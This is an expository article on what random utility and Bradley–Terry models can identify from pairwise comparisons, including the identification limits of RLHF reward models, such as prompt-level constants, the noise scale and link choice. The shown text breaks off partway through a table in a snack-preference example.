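# What random utility and Bradley–Terry models can identify from pairwise comparisons

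## Utilities, noisy choices and what it means to identify something

A pairwise comparison is a single answer to the question of which of two options someone prefers. Psychologists began to model such answers in the 1920s, and statisticians have since used them to rank chess players, wines, universities and typefaces. Developers of large language models now collect them in large numbers by asking people to read two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, people often find comparing options easier than rating them, and do it more reliably.

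But the analyst usually wants a utility for each option, a number that measures how much the option is worth to the person choosing. Nobody observes this number, so the analyst estimates it from choices using a statistical model. Some features of the fitted utilities come from the choices, some come from the model, and others can't be determined however many people answer.

### Random utility

People often choose differently when offered the same two options more than once. The pair probability $p_{AB}$ is the probability that the chooser picks A over B, where the chooser may be a particular person or a random member of a population.

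A random utility model accounts for the variation by making the utilities themselves random. Option A has a fixed part $u_A$ and a noise term $\varepsilon_A$, option B likewise, and the chooser takes whichever total is higher:

$$p_{AB} = \Pr(u_A + \varepsilon_A > u_B + \varepsilon_B) = \Pr(\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < u_A - u_B).$$

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed a model of this kind in 1927, thought of the noise as error in perceiving how strong each option is. Economists more often think of it as everything that affects a choice but that the analyst doesn't record. The formula is the same either way, and it depends only on the utility gap and the distribution of the noise gap. As *Chapter 3 Static Discrete Choice Models* points out, the probability therefore doesn't change after adding a constant to every utility or multiplying all the utilities, noise included, by the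 same positive number.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from this definition to a usable formula, the analyst has to pick a distribution for the noise. One choice is the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of a great many independent draws. Suppose each noise term is an independent Gumbel draw with $\Pr(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-\beta x})$, where a large $\beta$ means little noise. Write $w_A = e^{\beta u_A}$ and $w_B = e^{\beta u_B}$. The total utility of A then falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-w_A e^{-\beta x})$, and the total utility of B with probability $\exp(-w_B e^{-\beta x})$. A wins if its total lands at some $x$ and B's total lands below it. Summing over all values of $x$ gives

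$$p_{AB} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \beta w_A e^{-\beta x} \exp\!\big(-(w_A + w_B)\, e^{-\beta x}\big)\, dx = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}.$$

The last step works because the integrand equals $w_A/(w_A+w_B)$ times the density of another Gumbel variable, one with weight $w_A + w_B$, and a density integrates to one. Dividing top and bottom by $w_A$ turns the result into

$$p_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(u_A - u_B)}} = \sigma\big(\beta(u_A - u_B)\big),$$

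where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which economists know as the logit model for two options. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The factor $\beta$ is the inverse of the noise scale, that is, of how much randomness there is in choices relative to utility differences.

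If $\beta = 1$ and the utility difference is 1, the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.73$, so the chooser takes A about 73 times in 100, at odds of 2.7 to 1. An analyst who knows that A wins 73% of the time can recover the utility difference by taking the logit of that probability, which is the logarithm of its odds, or $\log(0.73/0.27) = 0.99$.

Thurstone used normal noise. The difference of two independent normal variables is also normal, so the pair probability becomes $\Phi\big((u_A - u_B)/s\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in noise. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller or probit model. The link function, here $\sigma$ or $\Phi$, turns a utility difference into a pair probability.

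How much does the choice matter? With $\beta = 1$ a Gumbel draw has variance $\pi^2/6$, as Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, sets out, so the gap between two draws has a standard deviation of about 1.81. Giving the normal model the same spread makes the two comparable:

| Utility difference | Probability of choosing A, logistic link | Probability of choosing A, normal link |
|---|---|---|
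| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.709 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.997 |

Few data sets could distinguish these columns, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar. The relative gap is wider for lopsided pairs. At a difference of 5, the worse option wins about 7 times in 1,000 under the logistic link and about 3 times in 1,000 under the normal one.

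Some explanations of how sensations arise favour one noise distribution over the other. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution tends to the normal; if it is the largest of them, its distribution tends to the Gumbel or a close relative, and the Bradley–Terry formula follows. But a good fit does not confirm the explanation. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (Carson, Sun and Sun, 2024) replaces the Gumbel with its mirror image, whose long tail is on the other side. With two options, the two models are equivalent, and their predictions diverge only as the number of options grows. With more than two options, Gumbel noise also implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer), a property that pairs alone cannot test.

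### Identification and estimation

The skew of the noise is a first example of something that no amount of pairwise data can settle. Econometricians say that such a feature is not identified. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) sorts more than two dozen variants of the term into one scheme. He asks whether somebody who knew the whole population behind the data would then know the parameter. For comparisons, unlimited data would give the exact pair probability for every pair in the study. A parameter is identified if those probabilities, together with the model, leave only one possible value for it.

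Estimation is a separate problem from identification and comes after it. Suppose 73 of 100 answers choose A. Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$, the usual 95% interval for the utility difference runs from 0.55 to 1.44. With 7,300 choices of A in 10,000 answers, it runs from 0.95 to 1.04, so the first interval was wide only because the sample was small. However, no number of answers will show whether the utilities are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100, because the difference is the same in both cases.

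Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, their entry in the New Palgrave dictionary of economics, call two models observationally equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for everything one could observe. They call a feature identified if it is the same in all observationally equivalent models. So one can prove that a feature is not identified by finding two models that imply the same observable probabilities but differ on that feature.

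In their illustration, a variable has mean $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. Data on it determine the difference, but infinitely many pairs $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ fit equally well, and we need outside information to choose among them. The same applies to utilities. If comparisons give $u_A - u_B = 1$ and we know from another source that A is worth exactly three times as much as B, then $u_B = 0.5$ and $u_A = 1.5$. These two levels are only as reliable as the factor of three.

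Identification always requires a model, as Lewbel insists, and the model includes assumptions about how the data were collected. A wrong assumption can identify a parameter just as well as a right one. In a Bayesian analysis, a proper prior always yields a posterior, even for an unidentified parameter, but the data cannot change the prior odds between two observationally equivalent values.

A weaker standard is generic identification. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a parameter as generically identified if the data determine it for all values outside a set of measure zero. A value drawn at random from a continuous distribution would fall outside that set with probability one. Results about mixtures of several Bradley–Terry models often establish only generic identification.

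### Three kinds of comparison data

The quantities that unlimited data would reveal depend on who answered which questions. In the simplest case, one person answers every question many times, and with enough repetitions the analyst learns that person's probability of choosing each option in every pair. Such data are scarce because people get tired and remember their earlier answers.

Much more often, the data come from a pool of anonymous people who give one answer each. The analyst can then learn the population's pair probabilities, which are averages over everyone in the pool, but not how one person's answers would be related to each other. A pair probability of 0.73 fits a population in which each person picks A with probability 0.73. It fits equally well with strong heterogeneity (differences in utilities between respondents), where 73% of people always pick A and the rest never do. Data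 that originally identified respondents have the same limitation once the identifying column is removed.

In the remaining case, the analyst knows who gave each answer but has only a few answers from each person. If everybody answers the same three questions, there are eight possible patterns of answers, and as the number of people grows, the analyst learns exactly how common each pattern is. These frequencies contain more information than the pooled averages. But "unlimited" refers to the number of people, and adding more of them doesn't add to the three answers the analyst has from any one respondent.

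### How developers fit reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score, and then train the language model to produce replies that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, follow a pair from PRISM, a public data set. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source, and the respondent preferred the second reply. To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and put in its place one that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and reply $y$. They then adjust the parameters, a small batch of comparisons at a time,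 to minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the reply the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one. If the preferred reply already scores 1 point higher, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss; had the person chosen the other reply, it would have added 1.31. The procedure is logistic regression on reward differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, equivalently, as maximum likelihood for a binary logit model of choice.

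Players in a chess league meet repeatedly, so one can estimate a strength for each. In language-model data, most prompt–reply pairs occur only once, as *ResponseRank* (2025) observes, so developers estimate the parameters of a shared function instead of a separate utility for each item. This function can also score replies that nobody has compared, which is necessary because the later training step uses a single score for every reply the language model produces. Neither reason has much to do with whether the respondents share a utility function. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) nonetheless describes the single score, fitted by maximum likelihood under a random utility model, as the standard arrangement.

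*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry step, including transitive preferences and the absence of annotator effects, and notes that real data often violate them. Combining these with the conditions in the Gumbel derivation leaves four assumptions.

- There is one utility function, and it serves for everybody. Where respondents differ, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* argues, the pooled score is no neutral "human preference": it reflects an aggregation rule that depends on whom the developers sampled and which loss they minimised.
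- The link is logistic. Pair probabilities depend on utility differences alone, and they do so through $\sigma$ and no other curve. Fang and colleagues mention recent work that leaves the link unspecified, but developers who use the standard loss have already fixed it.
- The noise scale is common to all. Bierlaire states the condition for the logit model in general: the noise has the same parameters for each individual and each alternative. A careful expert and a hurried annotator therefore share one $\beta$, and so do a pair of short factual replies and a pair of long essays.
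- Answers are independent of one another once one knows which pairs people compared. Fang and colleagues point out that this quietly takes the selection of pairs to be unrelated to the utilities. Developers who choose the next pairs by looking at current scores may break that condition, and one person who answers fifty questions with the same pet dislike of long replies breaks independence in another way.

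## What the Bradley–Terry model recovers when it is true

Suppose that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right: one set of utilities serves for everybody, and the logistic formula gives every pair probability. Solving the formula for the utilities gives

$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} = \beta\,(u_A-u_B),$$

so the log odds of a pair equal the utility difference times $\beta$. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\beta = 1$ until the noise scale comes up again. Unlimited data reveal the log odds of every pair, and since these contain only differences, they fix the utilities only up to an added constant.

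### An example with three options

Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. The log odds are about 1 and 2. A is therefore worth 3 more than C, and the model predicts that A beats C with probability $\sigma(3) = 0.95$, although nobody has compared the two. Multiplying the odds of 2.7 to 1 and 7.4 to 1 gives the same answer, about 20 to 1.

The analyst has to choose a zero before writing down the utilities. Fang and colleagues list two common conventions: setting one option's utility to zero, or making all the utilities sum to zero. With C at zero, the utilities of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, and A looks one and a half times as good as B. With the sum at zero, they are 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67, and A looks four times as good as B. Ratios of utilities are therefore meaningless here, but ratios of differences are meaningful because they don't depend on the convention. B's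 lead over C is twice A's lead over B in both cases.

The prediction for A and C also lets the analyst test the model. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), some set of utilities reproduces the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle. Here, the sum from A to B to C and back to A is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. If A had beaten C only 80% of the time, the last term would have been −1.39, and no utilities could have matched all three probabilities. Ten options have 45 pair probabilities but only nine free utility differences, so the model can fail in many ways.

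Comparisons can pass the test even when the fitted score does not measure what the analyst cares about. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers annotators who partly fall back on a default, such as a taste for concise answers. If the default behaves like a score, the log-odds around each cycle still sum to zero, and the fitted reward includes the default. For example, if the longer of two replies is better by 0.5 but the default favours the shorter one by 0.8, the fit puts the shorter reply ahead by 0.3, and the analyst cannot detect the error from the comparisons.

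### Which comparisons are needed

Analysts rarely have data on every pair of options. The comparison graph shows which utility differences the data identify. It has a dot for each option and a line between any two options that somebody has compared. If a path of lines leads from one option to another, adding the log odds along the path gives their utility difference. So the data identify all the differences if the graph is connected, meaning that a path joins every pair of options.

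If the comparison graph is disconnected, the utilities in each piece are identified only up to a separate constant. Suppose people compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs. The log odds might show that A is 1 better than B and C is 2 better than D. Utilities of 1, 0, 2 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit these answers, and so do 1, 0, 52 and 50. Comparing B with C would determine the utilities of one pair relative to the other. In general, connecting a graph in $K$ pieces takes $K-1$ extra pairs, each joining two pieces that are not yet connected.

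With finite data, a connected comparison graph does not guarantee a finite estimate. In the round-robin tournaments Zermelo studied in 1929, everyone plays everyone, so the graph is connected, but a player who wins every game still has no finite estimated strength. Suppose B beats C in all ten of their comparisons. A utility difference of 3 gives that result a probability of 0.62, a difference of 5 gives it 0.94, and a difference of 10 gives it 0.9995, so the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows and never reaches a maximum. Ford proved in 1957, as Fang and colleagues recount, that a unique finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists exactly when the results are strongly connected. This means that however you split the options into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other.

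More answers usually solve the problem. If the true probability is 0.88, B wins ten times in a row 28% of the time, but fifty times in a row only about once in 600. When analysts can't collect more answers, they add a penalty or a prior that pulls the utilities together. The estimate is then always finite, but Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, warn that its size depends mainly on the strength of the penalty. If we put a normal prior with mean zero on the difference between B and C, the most probable difference after ten wins is 1.6 when the prior variance is 1, 3.4 when it is 10 and 5.2 when it is 100.

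An assumption about features can make up for missing comparisons. Li and Xu study utilities that are weighted sums of an option's features, and they give an example with four options that are compared only within two separate pairs. The options could be flats with a balcony, a parking space, both or neither. People compare the flat that has both with the flat that has neither, and the flat with only a balcony with the flat with only parking. If "both" beats "neither" at log odds of 3, the two features together are worth 3. If the balcony beats the parking space at log odds of 1, it is worth 1 more. So the balcony is worth 2 and the parking space 1, which gives all four utilities even though nobody compared flats across the pairs.

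But the result depends on a balcony and a parking space together being worth the sum of their separate values. If having both adds a bonus of 0.5, a balcony worth 1.75 and a parking space worth 0.75 fit the same answers equally well.

### Rewards are comparable only within a prompt

The data behind reward models are disconnected in just this way. Annotators normally see two replies to one prompt, so no comparison links a reply to one prompt with a reply to another. Adding any function $C(x)$ of the prompt to the reward leaves every pair probability unchanged:

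$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+C(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+C(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* proves that this is a general property of the likelihood. A reward model could score good replies to cooking questions at 5 and good replies to legal questions at −40 and still fit the comparisons perfectly.

Whether this matters depends on what the developers do with the scores. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out a general rule: ambiguity in a reward is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the application. The usual way of training a language model passes this test. Developers look for a policy, a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that gives the probability of each reply to each prompt. They maximise the average reward minus $\lambda$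 times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\lambda}}.$$

Adding $C(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{C(x)/\lambda}$, so the factor cancels. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, the reference model gives them equally often, and $\lambda = 1$. Rewards of 1 and 0 then give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do rewards of 101 and 100. The constant can still affect the stability of training. Rafailov and colleagues note that, without a suitable baseline, the updates in ordinary reinforcement learning can vary so much that learning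 becomes unstable.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It implicitly gives each reply the reward $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which fixes a particular $C(x)$ for each prompt. In the example, the two replies get 0.38 and −0.62. If the reference model had given the better reply 90% of the time, the same preferences would have produced 0.07 and −0.93. The difference is 1 in both cases, but the levels depend on the reference model, so they don't measure how good a reply is in absolute terms.

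Other uses of the scores do depend on the constants. A developer might show users only replies that score above 3, or send the lowest-scoring conversations to a human reviewer. Both rules compare rewards across prompts, and the data do not justify such comparisons. Comparing two language models by their average reward over the same prompts avoids this problem, because each prompt's constant enters both averages and cancels in the difference.

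Combining several reward models can go wrong even within one prompt. Some developers train an ensemble and, to be cautious, give each reply the lowest score from any member. Suppose one member scores two replies 2 and 1, and another scores them 10 and 12. The lowest scores are 2 and 1, so the first reply wins. Subtracting 10 from both of the second member's scores doesn't change how well it fits the data, but the lowest scores are now 0 and 1, so the second reply wins. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) identifies this problem and solves it with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls every pair towards an average of zero. This makes scores comparable across ensemble members but not across prompts, because a pair of excellent replies and a pair of terrible ones both end up centred on zero.

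### What could link the prompts

Asking people to compare replies to different prompts provides data that links the prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. It recommends mixing prompts because replies to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes them easier for annotators to judge correctly. Such pairs would also connect the comparison graph. This requires the extra assumption that people use the same utilities when they judge a recipe against a piece of legal advice as when they judge two recipes.

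Another fix is to include an option of known value. Skalse and colleagues consider people who compare stretches of an agent's behaviour, where the value of a stretch is the discounted sum of the rewards for its steps. If the comparisons include single steps and the empty stretch, unlimited data determine the reward of every possible step, given $\beta$. The empty stretch has a value of zero by definition, so comparing a step with it reveals the step's reward directly. When people compare only complete runs from the start, no option has a known value, and changing the rewards so that every run's total shifts by the same amount doesn't affect the comparisons. A reward model would need a similar reference point for each prompt, such as a reply whose value everyone has agreed on in advance.

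In practice, developers usually let the neural network fill the gap. A trained network gives every prompt and reply a definite score, which implies some choice of $C(x)$. That choice depends on the network's starting weights, architecture and training procedure. This resembles the example of the flats, where shared features connected options that nobody had compared, but there the analyst had stated the assumption that connected them. If the network's last layer takes a weighted sum of features, the comparisons also can't determine the weight of a feature that depends only on the prompt. For example, a feature that records whether the prompt is about law has the same value for both replies.

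Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about moving a learned reward to a new environment. They write that when the new environment has very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others. The network's predictions may be good, but within-prompt comparisons can't confirm them.

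### The unit of utility

So far $\beta$ has been 1. If it is unknown, the data determine only the product $\beta(u_A - u_B)$. A pair probability of 0.73 fits a utility difference of 1 with $\beta = 1$, a difference of 10 with $\beta = 0.1$, or a difference of 0.5 with $\beta = 2$. Li and Xu therefore fix the noise scale in advance. The fitted utilities are in units of the noise scale, so "B is worth 2 more than C" means the difference is twice the noise scale.

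If the same people answered more carefully, so that $\beta$ doubled, A would beat B 88% of the time instead of 73%, and the fitted difference would double from 1 to 2 even though their tastes hadn't changed. If the noise scale differs from person to person, the unit of the fitted difference does too.

Unlike adding a constant, changing the unit changes the trained language model. The fitted reward is $\beta u$, so the KL-penalised policy depends on $\beta u/\lambda$. Suppose the reference model gives two replies equally often, their true utilities differ by 1, and $\lambda = 0.5$. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the better reply 88% of the time. If the annotators had been more hurried and $\beta$ had been 0.5, it would do so 73% of the time. Developers can compensate by changing $\lambda$, but they can't work out by how much from comparisons alone.

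Separating $\beta$ from the utilities requires a utility difference known from another source. If A and B differ by 10 units on some outside scale, then log odds of 1 imply $\beta = 0.1$, and dividing the other pairs' log odds by 0.1 gives their utility differences on that scale. This assumes that the noise is the same for every pair.

### How much data it takes

Two designs can identify the same differences but need very different amounts of data. With ten options of nearly equal utility and 450 answers, a round robin gives each of the 45 pairs ten answers, and the standard error of any utility difference is about 0.28. If the options are instead arranged in a chain and only neighbours are compared, each of the nine pairs gets 50 answers. The standard error between neighbours is still about 0.28, but between the two ends it is 0.85, because the errors accumulate along the chain. A good design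 doesn't have to cover every pair, however. According to Fang and colleagues, accurate estimates of all $n$ utilities need on the order of $n \log n$ randomly chosen pairs. For 1,000 options, that means thousands of pairs out of almost half a million.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend this reasoning to reward models. They find that how often a fitted score puts two replies in the right order depends on margin and connectivity. The margin is the true score difference between the replies. The order is right as long as the estimation error is smaller than the margin.

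Connectivity measures how well the collected comparisons can distinguish the score functions that the model could represent. For two such functions $f$ and $g$, write $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ for the score differences they give to a pair. The connectivity degree is

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\text{average variance of } f-g \text{ within a test prompt}}.$$

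The numerator is small if $f$ and $g$ nearly agree on the pairs that people compared, and the denominator is large if they disagree on the replies that matter at test time. A value of zero means that some functions differ on the test but can't be distinguished by the data, however many answers people give. The denominator uses the variance within each prompt, so prompt-level constants don't affect it. For a plain list of options, the measure reduces to the Fiedler value, a standard measure of how well connected a graph is. With the same total number of answers, this value is about twenty times as large for the ten-option round robin as for the chain.

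Pukdee and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the accuracy. For any threshold $k$, the share of test pairs ranked correctly is at least the share with a margin of $k$ or more, minus an error term proportional to $1/(k^2\lambda_{\text{conn}})$. The error term shrinks with more data or a simpler class of score functions.

They tested this on 16 artificial items whose true scores they knew. Spacing the scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy, mostly when there were few comparisons and for the pairs whose scores had been closest together. In another experiment, they varied how they drew the losing replies. When these were almost always very bad or almost always very good, connectivity and accuracy both fell, though high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing the losing replies to maximise connectivity helped only if the margins were already large.

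Even when the data obeyed the Bradley–Terry model, the average error in the pair probabilities fell slowly, from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 points with 131,072. If the error had shrunk in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, it would have fallen to about 0.2 points, so the network's training probably accounts for much of the remaining error.

The same researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real data sets and tested every model on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instruction-following comparisons.

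| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but does better than the two data sets that emphasise safety, which fits the idea that coverage of the test questions matters. But four data sets are weak evidence. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and does slightly better, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of being tested on data like its own. The test labels also came from another reward model instead of people.

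Large margins make it harder to estimate the size of a utility difference, as opposed to its sign. With 100 answers, the standard error of the log odds is 0.20 for an evenly matched pair and 0.46 for a pair in which one option is chosen with probability 0.95, because one-sided answers carry less information. Li and Xu have to assume a limit on how lopsided the pairs can be, because the worst-case error may otherwise be unbounded. Under that assumption, they derive a sample size beyond which a finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists with high probability, without a penalty or prior. Some earlier bounds depended on the feature combination that the questions measured worst, so one poorly measured combination could spoil the guarantee for all the weights. Li and Xu's condition for near-optimal accuracy depends instead on how the uncertainty is spread over all the combinations.

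Other signals can reduce the number of comparisons needed. *ResponseRank* uses the time people take to answer, on the assumption that a quick choice indicates a large utility difference. It ranks answers by speed only within groups, such as those of a single annotator, because some people answer faster than others. In synthetic tests, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit using 61–83% as much data. Those tests used simulated response times that carried information about the utility differences, so the saving with real annotators depends on how closely their speed follows the strength of their preferences.

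## How much of the utility scale comes from the assumed noise

The last section took the logistic link for granted. To see what the link contributes, take one person who has answered every question so often that the analyst knows the pair probabilities exactly. This person picks A over C 90% of the time and B over C 99% of the time. The logistic and normal links turn these probabilities into different utilities:

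| | Logistic link | Normal link |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead over C | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| B's lead over C | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| Ratio of B's lead to A's | 2.09 | 1.82 |
| B's lead over A | 2.40 | 1.04 |
| Predicted probability of choosing B over A | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The columns are in different units, so only the ratios within each column can be compared. Both columns come from the same choices, but the step from A to B is larger than the step from C to A under the logistic link and smaller under the normal link.

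The link also affects a language model trained on these utilities. Suppose the reference model gives replies A, B and C equally often, and we scale the utilities so that A's is 2.20 higher than C's under both links. With the KL penalty from the last section and $\lambda = 1$, the trained model gives B 11 times as often as A if the developers assumed the logistic link, and 6 times as often if they assumed the normal one.

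Under either link, a small change in a probability near 0 or 1 means a large change in utility. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) studies how sensitive this makes the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a fitted Bradley–Terry model gives A a 0.9999 chance of beating B, and B a 0.02 chance of beating C. Multiplying the odds gives about 204 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.995. If the first probability is 0.9801 instead, the prediction falls to 0.50. With the normal link, the original two probabilities give a prediction of 0.95.

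### Recovering the link and the utilities together

An analyst who doesn't know the link can still rank utility differences, because every link is increasing. If the person picks A over C 90% of the time and B over A more than 90% of the time, B's lead over A is larger than A's lead over C. *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), by the economist Gérard Debreu, shows when such rankings are enough to determine the sizes of the differences.

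His main condition concerns pairs of pairs. For any four options,

$$p_{AB} \ge p_{CD} \quad \text{if and only if} \quad p_{AC} \ge p_{BD}.$$

If the probability of winning increases with the utility difference, and A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then A must beat C at least as often as B beats D, because $u_A - u_B \ge u_C - u_D$ rearranges to $u_A - u_C \ge u_B - u_D$. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and C beats D 70% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time while B beats D 65% of the time. The first two probabilities imply $u_A + u_D > u_B + u_C$, and the last two imply the opposite, so no increasing link can fit all four.

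Debreu also assumes a rich set of options. If one option beats A with probability 0.6 and another beats it with probability 0.9, then for every probability in between, some option must beat A with that probability. Under both conditions, the pair probabilities determine the utilities up to an added constant and a choice of unit. Choices between lotteries can also give such a scale, but they require their own assumptions.

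Suppose an analyst can make lemonade with any amount of sugar for a person who likes it sweet. The analyst starts with one lemonade, finds a sweeter one that the person prefers 73% of the time, then a third that the person prefers to the second 73% of the time, and so on. Equal probabilities mean equal utility differences under any link, so the lemonades are equally spaced in utility. The analyst can then identify the link by comparing lemonades several steps apart. If the person prefers the lemonade four steps up to the first 98.2% of the time, that fits the logistic link, whereas the normal link predicts 99.3%.

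With a finite list of options, such a ladder may not exist. In the last section's example, A beat B 73% of the time, B beat C 88% of the time, and A beat C 95% of the time. Under the logistic link, B's lead over C was twice A's lead over B. If the link can be any increasing function, we can infer only that B's lead is larger, and it could be 1% larger or a hundred times larger. Suppose we add an option D that loses to B 73% of the time and beats C 73% of the time. B's lead over C is then exactly twice A's lead over B, whatever the link. More options therefore narrow the range of possible utilities, but they usually leave more than one possibility unless they form a ladder like this one.

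The methods in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) learn a language model's policy directly from comparisons, without recovering the utilities or restricting the link. They work even when the data don't identify the underlying reward, but they assume that the class of policies the developers search contains the best policy under their penalty.

### Pairs that are hard to compare

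So far, we have assumed the same link and noise scale for every pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one by fixing this scale at 1, among other assumptions. If the scale can vary between pairs, log odds of 1 might mean a utility difference of 1 in an easy comparison or 5 in a hard one.

In an old example, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell makes the bicycle slightly better, so the child immediately prefers it to the plain one, but still can't decide between the bicycle with the bell and the pony. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an option that almost always beats the bicycle should almost always beat the pony too.

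The moderate utility model allows for such cases by dividing the utility difference by a distance:

$$p_{ij} = F\!\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{d_{ij}}\right).$$

Here $F$ is an increasing link and $d_{ij}$ measures how different the options are, and therefore how hard they are to compare. The distances must obey the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two options is never longer than the distance through a third. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) proves that a set of pair probabilities fits this model exactly when it satisfies moderate transitivity. This means that if A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least one half, then the probability that A beats C must be above the lower of those two probabilities, unless all three are equal. Models with a single link for all pairs require strong transitivity, under which the probability that A beats C must be at least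 the higher of the two.

Tversky and Russo (1969), as described by He and Natenzon, asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Under the logistic link, the log odds are 1.73 and 0.71, so the same difference in area looks 2.4 times as large in the first pair. Changing the link doesn't remove this discrepancy, because the two smaller rectangles tied with each other, so the larger one should have done equally well against both.

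Moderate transitivity still rules out many patterns. Weak transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. If all the probabilities are different, weak transitivity allows six rankings of the probabilities for three options, and moderate transitivity allows four of those six. With five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the rankings that weak transitivity allows.

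The model still identifies which option in a pair has the higher utility, as long as the link is symmetric, but it identifies much less about the sizes of the differences. He and Natenzon also report an experiment on female túngara frogs choosing between recorded male calls. Call B beat A in 63% of trials, A beat C in 84%, and B beat C in 69%. If the log odds are read as utility differences, the first two pairs put A's lead over C at about three times B's lead over A. In the moderate utility model, the log odds are instead the utility difference divided by a distance between the two options. Because these distances satisfy the triangle inequality, A's lead over C must be between 0.34 and 0.97 times B's lead over A. The pair with the most one-sided choices therefore has the smallest utility difference. This range still depends on assuming a logistic $F$.

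To narrow down how much of the scale comes from the assumed noise, the analyst could include pairs whose utility difference is known from another source, as Tversky and Russo could by measuring the rectangles they used. The error rates in those pairs would show how hard each comparison is.

### Hard comparisons or different tastes

Many experiments pool answers from different people, which creates another possible explanation for failures of strong transitivity. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment with snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. The last figure should be at least 84% under strong transitivity. Perhaps KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare. But the following population, in which everyone always chooses according to a fixed ranking,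 produces exactly the same numbers:

| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
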